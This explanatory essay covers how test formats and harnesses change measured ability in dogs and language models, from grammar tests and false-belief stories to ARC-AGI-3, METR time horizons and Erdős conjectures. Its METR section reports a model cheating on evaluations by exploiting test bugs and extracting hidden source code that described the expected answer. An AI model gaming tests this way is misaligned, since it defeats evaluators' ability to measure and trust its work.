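Recent studies have found that gifted dogs can do more than memorise names. Scientific American reports a 2025 experiment in which dogs learned one word for toys they tugged and another for toys they fetched. They then played with new toys of both kinds without hearing any names for them. When their owners asked for a toy by one of the two words, seven dogs chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024), in *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, tested five gifted dogs' memory for the names of 12 toys two years after they had learned them, and the dogs still knew between three and nine.

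Some gifted dogs can even learn the names of new toys by overhearing people talk to each other, as children can at 18 months (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2026, *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*). According to Michigan Public (2026), they could do this even when the toy was out of sight, if their owner was looking at its hiding place. An owner's gaze may be an important part of how a dog learns, even though it would ruin a test of what the dog already knows.

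An interest in people may be part of the talent for learning object names. In *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*, Sommese, Miklósi and colleagues (2026) compared 10 gifted border collies with 21 typical ones. They found no clear difference between the groups in how the dogs explored named, unnamed and new toys. But the gifted dogs more often interacted with their owners while holding a toy, usually a new one.

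This habit could help a dog learn names, because an owner will probably talk about a toy the dog offers. It could equally result from learning them, since gifted dogs have had years of play and praise for bringing the right toy. The gifted dogs were also older, averaging 6.4 years compared with 3.4 for the other dogs. To find out which came first, researchers would have to observe puppies before any of them knew a name. If one dog in 34 has the talent, they would need about 340 puppies to expect ten gifted ones.

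## Language models that fail because of how the question is put

An ordinary dog may recognise a toy's name but still be unable to fetch the toy when it hears the name. Similarly, some language models gave correct English sentences higher probabilities than incorrect ones, yet scored near chance when researchers asked them which sentences were correct.

### Two ways to test a model's grammar

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers can also use these probabilities to work out how probable a whole sentence is:

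P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

The bar means "given". Researchers can test a model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. They can prompt the model, which means asking it in words whether a sentence is correct, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". After "Every child", a model might give "has" a probability of 2% and "have" 0.05%. If "studied" is equally likely after either, the correct sentence is 40 times as probable as the incorrect one, and the model passes. But if a researcher asks the same model whether each sentence is good English, it might give "Yes" a probability of 70% for the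 correct sentence and 68% for the incorrect one. It would then answer "Yes" both times and score 50%, the same as guessing.

Besides applying grammar, the model has to interpret the question, understand what "good English" means and report a judgement. A model that has learned English grammar well could still fail if the word "grammatical" had never appeared in its training data.

Probabilities have a drawback too, because they depend on what a sentence is about. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge". People rarely write about several moons. Their mathematical account shows why minimal pairs get round this. Let P(m) be the probability that someone wants to express the message m, ε the small chance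 of a grammatical error, and K the number of different errors possible. In simplified form:

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(same sentence with one error) ≈ P(m) × ε / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K / ε, and the message cancels out. If ε is 1% and K is 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its faulty version. But a faulty sentence about something 10,000 times as common would still be more probable than the correct one. The results fit this account. The two English models in the study preferred the correct sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a random correct sentence outscored a random incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after adjusting for length and word frequency.

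### Asking and measuring compared

Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and three smaller ones from Google. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge single sentences, and choose between two sentences. The grammar tests used 735 minimal pairs, and each task had three differently worded prompts.

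Measuring probabilities gave the best score in nearly every case. Prompts that showed both sentences of a pair worked better than prompts that showed one, at least for models that scored above chance. Answers agreed less with the probabilities as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failing on prompts can't by itself establish that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

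A small trial in Chinese had the opposite result. GPT-3.5 got about 60% of the pairs right when judged by the probabilities it assigned to the sentences, and 80% when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, benefited from seeing more Chinese before the test sentence. If so, the probability test also made the task harder, because it presented each sentence alone.

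Hu and Levy argue that a language model's probabilities can contain information that its answers to prompts fail to reflect. They were replying to the linguist Roni Katzir, who had rejected the idea that these systems have hidden competence. He argued that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time and resources don't help a language model, so its failures always reflect its competence. His premise is also less plausible now, because models often do better when they can write out their working first.

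### Heavier demands on smaller models

Extra task demands tend to hinder younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands also hinder weaker models more than stronger ones. They used 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Two of their tests compared writing an answer with choosing one. One test included a problem in which a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The model either had to write the answer or only had to give $1.50 a higher probability than $3. The other test used analogies between grids of digits. Two further tests, on grammar and predicting a missing word, compared asking the model in a prompt with measuring its probabilities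 directly.

The gap between the easier and the harder format tended to shrink as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. It was nearly flat in one family of models, Pythia. Hu and Frank also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and found that progress showed up earlier in the easier format.

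Some of this gap probably doesn't reflect hidden ability. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by luck, but it will almost never write it by luck. A weak model would therefore show a gap even if it had no hidden ability. On the trick questions, the smaller models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they much more strongly preferred odd answers that were neither. They would pass the choice test without having solved the problem.

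The grammar test avoids this difficulty because guessing scores 50% in both formats, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The effect was much clearer for word prediction, where direct measurement matches the models' training task. Demands of this kind did hide knowledge in small models, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much knowledge they hid.

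### Giving people and models the same test

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked people and several models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. They concluded that the models couldn't tell which were grammatical and tended to say yes to everything. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, turned the sentences into minimal pairs, in which a grammatical sentence is matched with a slightly different ungrammatical one. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability almost every time. The one exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, and people scored only 47.1% on those sentences.

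The original test had also differed between people and models. People pressed one of two keys, whereas the models wrote free answers that the researchers had to classify. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. Two older models stayed near chance even then.

The answer key may also be wrong. It listed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted that kind of sentence. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people respond to items from nine AI tests, mostly of social, moral and humorous judgement. On average, their responses matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants moved sliders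 instead of choosing an option, which may have affected the figures. Still, a model can evidently lose marks on such tests by answering as most people would.

People and models may also get different amounts of practice before a test. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind re-examined an earlier comparison of the two. The test used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which each verb has to agree with a noun some distance away. The people got instructions and practice before the test, and the models got neither. When Lampinen added a short prompt with a few examples, a large model did better than the people had, and it handled deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

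Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have started at chance on the hardest sentences. They may have needed practice to learn what the task was or how to handle the sentences. The examples given to the model may likewise have shown it what the task was or taught it how to handle the sentences. His experiment is good evidence that the earlier comparison was unfair, but weaker evidence that the model had the full ability before it saw the prompt.

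### One word in a test of false beliefs

A change of wording can also raise a score without revealing any ability. In a false-belief test, a character puts a book in a box, and somebody else moves it to a basket. The character should still expect the book to be in the box if she was away, but in the basket if she watched the move. Psychologists use the version in which she is away to test whether children understand that others can hold mistaken beliefs.

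Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models 192 variants of such stories and compared the probabilities of the two locations as the last word. Half the stories ended with a phrase like "she thinks the book is in the", and half with one like "she goes to get the book from the". These are the percentages correct for four sizes of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, at the end of its main training. The last two columns average the two kinds of story:

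| Parameters | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" | Both, "goes" | Both, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 | 51 | 52 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 | 52 | 63 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 | 72 | 56 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 | 79 | 67 |

When the question included "thinks", the two largest models named the original location whether or not the character had seen the move, and their overall scores fell. The false-belief stories alone would suggest that "thinks" makes the question clearer and reveals an understanding of other minds, but the true-belief stories rule this out for these two models.

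Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose that the models learned this from ordinary usage. People often say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt that it is, and "Alex knows" when they're sure. To test the word's influence, the researchers recorded the difference in a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity between the two phrasings. Adding this difference while the model processed "goes" stories raised its false-belief score and lowered its true-belief score, which is fairly direct evidence that the phrasing caused the shift.

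Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models on the same stories and compared their answers with those of 613 people. The word "thinks" shifted people's answers towards the original location too, about as strongly as it shifted a typical model's. But people got 82.7% right overall, compared with 74.5% for the best model and 56.4% for the average one. Both groups only had to complete a sentence, so an awkward response format probably doesn't explain the gap. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

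### Room to work things out

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase contained no arithmetic, but it led the model to write out intermediate results, which it could then use in later steps.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out such working without being asked, so the phrase now matters much less. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that these models scored nearly perfectly on stories about what characters mean, though they had slightly more trouble with sarcasm and double bluffs. The models also did very well on false-belief stories, but the standard version is so famous that they may have learned its pattern.

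Kouwenhoven and colleagues found, by contrast, that training for reasoning made models more sensitive to the word "thinks". Their method measures the probability of the next word before the model can write out any reasoning. A direct measurement that removes a demand on an ordinary model may therefore disadvantage a reasoning model.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there. The other two involve jumping checkers and stacking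 blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles well, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

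Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the help of an AI model. He objected that the test required complete lists of moves, which could exceed the models' output limits, and that some models stopped early and wrote that the list would be too long. He pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

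The point about unsolvable puzzles is plainly right, but the output limit explains less of the failure. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If writing a move takes about ten tokens, Apple's 64,000-token limit allows about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). Claude's accuracy had already fallen to about zero at ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves.

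Rare errors could explain much of the remaining collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve a tower of 7 disks in 88% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in 2%. Its score would collapse although its skill at each move stayed the same. Rare errors can't explain the river crossings. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve a tower that takes 31.

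In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests. They let models solve the tower in stages, so that no single answer had to be long, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a crossing with more than five pairs can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people, and then one simple routine always works. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across.

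Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which took more than a million moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Their software gave the model the strategy, prompted it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The model only had to apply a rule correctly.

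Apple's test therefore understated what the models could do, most clearly where it marked them as failing puzzles that were impossible to solve. But the re-tests support part of its conclusion. These models, since overtaken by newer ones, could often state a method that they couldn't carry out reliably over hundreds of steps.

### Removing an obstacle or giving away the answer

Critics object that a model has no robust ability if it needs a helpful format. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that people can judge the grammar of a sentence by itself, so a model that needs a minimal pair differs from them. But when researchers measure probabilities, the model processes each sentence separately, and the researchers then compare the results to cancel out the effect of the subject matter. The model also applies the same grammar in ordinary writing, whenever it writes "has" after "Every child".

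The objection is stronger for tests of false belief, where changing one verb can reverse a model's answers. It also matters to anyone who wants to use a model to check grammar, because they need correct answers to questions, and the prompted score is a better guide to those than any comparison of probabilities.

Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer auxiliary demands as purer, though it isn't necessarily easier. Larger numbers make a sum harder, while putting the same sum into a story changes what the test requires besides arithmetic. By this standard, letting a model press one of two keys removes an auxiliary demand, but giving it the strategy for a puzzle supplies part of the answer. Worked examples can do either, because they may explain the task or teach the skill.

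As in tests of animals, a control that lacks the ability can show whether help removed an obstacle or supplied the answer. An earlier version of the model, saved before it learned the skill, could serve as the control and get the same help. Suppose the help raises the finished model's score on a two-choice test from 55% to 90%. If the earlier version stays at 50%, the help probably removed an obstacle. If it rises to 85%, the help supplied most of the answer. The earlier version must be able to follow the instructions, or it may fail for that reason alone.

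The test should also include items for which the same hint would lead to a wrong answer, as in the true-belief stories. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model asked for a program doesn't have to write out a long list of moves, but it may also be able to copy a program found in many textbooks. Researchers could start the disks in an unusual arrangement for which the standard program fails. If the model then wrote a correct program, this would show that it could work out the solution and that the long list had been the obstacle.

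## One AI system with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Rewording a question can change a language model's test score, and so can changing the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, published two scores for a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

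### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that the designers also avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 form a semi-private set for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. Both of Astra's scores come from the semi-private set.

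The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then:

level score = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the baseline can earn somewhat more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all games.

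Ten members of the public tried each game in person, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each game, not that everyone solved them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems against a human baseline. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, third of the four models tested. The April version of the paper uses an easier baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. If five people completed it, the third-best sets the baseline. With this baseline, the same model scores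 0.50%, the best of the four.

### What a model remembers between moves

At each turn, the harness sends the model the current grid and some record of the game so far. The model replies with text that contains an action. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness extracts the action, asks again if a structured reply is invalid, and records the step. It then makes the move and sends the next grid. The model itself keeps no memory of the game between turns, so it can use only the earlier observations and thoughts that the harness or the provider's software sends back to it.

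OpenAI examined this process after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways the harness lost information. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record has room for about 42 grids, but a single level of one public game can take a person 50 actions.

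OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

Under the scoring rule, a moderate loss of memory can lower a score sharply. Suppose a model that remembers everything matches the human baseline on all five levels of a game and scores 100%. Without its earlier reasoning, it still matches the baseline on the first two levels, but it needs twice as many actions on the next two because it has to rediscover the rules, and it gets stuck on the last. It then scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 32%, although it finished four of the five levels.

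### Astra's results and what they leave open

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that a model's developer designed. For Astra these are the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it replies:

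| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at every setting, and how much it reasoned before each move made little difference. At the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

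With the Standard harness, Astra seems to have lost points mainly by getting stuck rather than by using too many actions. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings, there were 480 combinations, and Astra failed with at least one harness in about two-thirds of them. Given the scores, nearly all of those combinations probably included a failure with the Standard harness. ARC Prize also says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as people do.

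ARC Prize does not report separate results for retained reasoning and compaction, so it is unclear how much each contributed. At the "none" setting, in the bottom row of the table, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra writes no private reasoning at that setting, there is nothing to retain, so the rise must come from compaction or some other difference in how the history is kept. But ARC Prize does not explain exactly what "none" switches off.

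It also doesn't explain why Astra, using the Standard harness, scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason in private works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. On the low setting, the model may reason briefly in private and then lose the result. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Several runs with each feature alone, with both and with neither would help settle these questions.

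### Testing the model or testing the system

ARC Prize uses a neutral harness for two main reasons. One is that it allows like-for-like comparisons between companies. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, says that TNW's own coverage did this too. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

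The other reason is that a harness can contain part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one for Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. In a version of another game, it raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. High scores on the public games alone are even weaker evidence, because a harness can be designed around those games. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, claims 99.95% on the public games, but that figure doesn't measure how well its system would do on games its designers had never seen.

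OpenAI argues that tests always measure a model together with the settings around it, and that these settings should match ordinary use. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve it. A harness that discards that reasoning tests the models under conditions they were not trained for.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted much of this argument. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which its testing policy describes as answers to different questions.

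The same interface can be harder for some test-takers than for others, as cage bars can be when researchers compare apes with children. A model trained to plan in private may keep poorer visible notes than one trained to write its plans down. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they were thinking on the previous move. The Provider Adapter gives Astra conditions closer to those of the human testers in this respect.

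Astra's 99.9% is therefore the better evidence of what it can do. Retained reasoning and compaction preserve the model's own work and add no information about the games. They are also not enough to produce a high score, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with both, though that was in OpenAI's own test on the public games. The 62.7% is a better guide to how Astra performs when it has to rely on visible notes, so it matters more to a company that connects Astra to software without these features.

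Neither score shows how widely the ability applies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 30.2% on the benchmark, nearly four times the previous record, but improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games. OpenAI could have trained Astra similarly. That might have raised both of Astra's scores, but it would not explain the gap between them, because the model was the same both times.

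Testing systems as people use them can introduce other obstacles. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long professional tasks, and where possible ran each model in its developer's own agent software. According to a Turkish report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had lowered both scores. Without the three fields in which the filters intervened, Astra came first. The full score measures what the product will do for a customer, but it may understate what the model could do without the filters.

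### Three time horizons for one model

A model's score can also depend on how evaluators count attempts that break the rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results of many software tasks, roughly:

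P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

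| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A few attempts at long tasks can have this much influence. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats four times. If β is 1, H is 40 hours times the ratio of successes to failures. Counting the cheating as failure makes the ratio 2 to 8, so H is 10 hours. Discarding the cheating makes it 2 to 4, which gives 20 hours, and counting it as success makes it 6 to 4, which gives 60 hours.

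METR considers none of its three values a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The lowest follows METR's standard method, but it partly reflects the model's propensity to cheat, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The highest credits the model for work it didn't do and is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The middle estimate discards the cheating attempts, which leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so its upper end is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different result with another prompt.

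METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. That fits METR's conclusion, but the estimate depends on counting every cheating attempt as a failure. A better check would be to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again, so that the model could pass only by solving them.

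## Rare successes that an AI system's average conceals

A 50% time horizon barely reflects long tasks that a model completes only occasionally. Yet one success is sometimes enough. For example, a mathematical conjecture needs only one correct proof, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

### Two open problems out of 68

In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a test of 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised them, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, chose them from the 652 still open. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that each had to be important enough for a human solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per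 conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models settled none. No mathematician had settled any of them when Bloom drew up the list, so 3% does not indicate weak ability as it would in a student's exam. Bloom also had to leave out problems that AI had already solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of similar importance by then.

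The format and the budget lower the score further. Writing a proof in Lean is an auxiliary demand, and it can be a large one. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof filled 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the scored run, but this didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch had enforced the limit using another model's prices, and Astra's were about twice as high.

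Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around it. The table combines the results with those of the scored run. It leaves out seven conjectures that Astra never settled and that are not in Epoch's count of repeated attempts:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
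| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsettled | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra disproved Conjecture 1, which concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two subsets have the same sum. According to the conjecture, the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

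The 3% average matches Astra's chances on almost none of these conjectures. Astra settled two of them on every attempt, sometimes with different arguments. On the conjectures in the table other than 1, 74 and 126, it succeeded twice in 178 attempts. Even a 5% chance on each of those attempts would have produced about nine successes, so Astra probably couldn't settle most of these conjectures at these budgets. The average hides a few successes among many failures, as it did for Oliva and the 33 dogs that trained with her.

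By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Such announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator", show that AI could find a solution but usually leave out the failures.

The 3% is still useful for estimating costs. The scored run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, or at least $44,000 each. Epoch concludes that AI breakthroughs on problems like these are "real but still fairly uncommon".

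### The chance of at least one success

Researchers measure occasional success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a model with a 5% chance per attempt, pass@20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate:

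pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so the formula gives the share with at least one success. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 3 complete runs out of 10 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. In May it reported 6 out of 10. The estimated chance of at least one complete run in three attempts is 71% for the April result and 97% for May. These estimates are rough because each is based on only ten runs. The true success rate behind 3 out of 10 could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

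The simple formula does not hold when attempts share a cause of failure. If the software always picks the most probable token, all 20 attempts will normally be identical and no better than one. A broken tool can ruin every attempt, and a model that reads its notes from an earlier attempt may repeat a mistake.

The formula also fails if p is an average over different tasks. Suppose one model has a 5% chance on every task, while another always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 5% on average, but with 20 attempts per task the first will solve 64% of the tasks and the second still 5%. Researchers therefore have to estimate pass@k for each task before averaging. Putting Astra's 3% into the formula would give about a 45% chance of settling a given conjecture in 20 attempts. The repeated attempts suggest that the chance is close to 100% for a few conjectures and far below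 45% for most others.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Pass@k is central to a dispute about whether training gives a model new abilities. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts maths or programming problems many times, a program checks the results, and the training makes successful answers more likely. Scores on single attempts rise considerably, either because the model has learned something new or because it now succeeds more often at what it could already do.

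Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the average success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

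Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average has risen from 6% to 40%, but given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

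Yue and colleagues also took the trained model's solutions to two problems and calculated how likely the base model was to produce them. They were about as likely as the base model's own more typical solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing abilities more frequent and does not add fundamentally new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast raised pass@k clearly above the base model's level.

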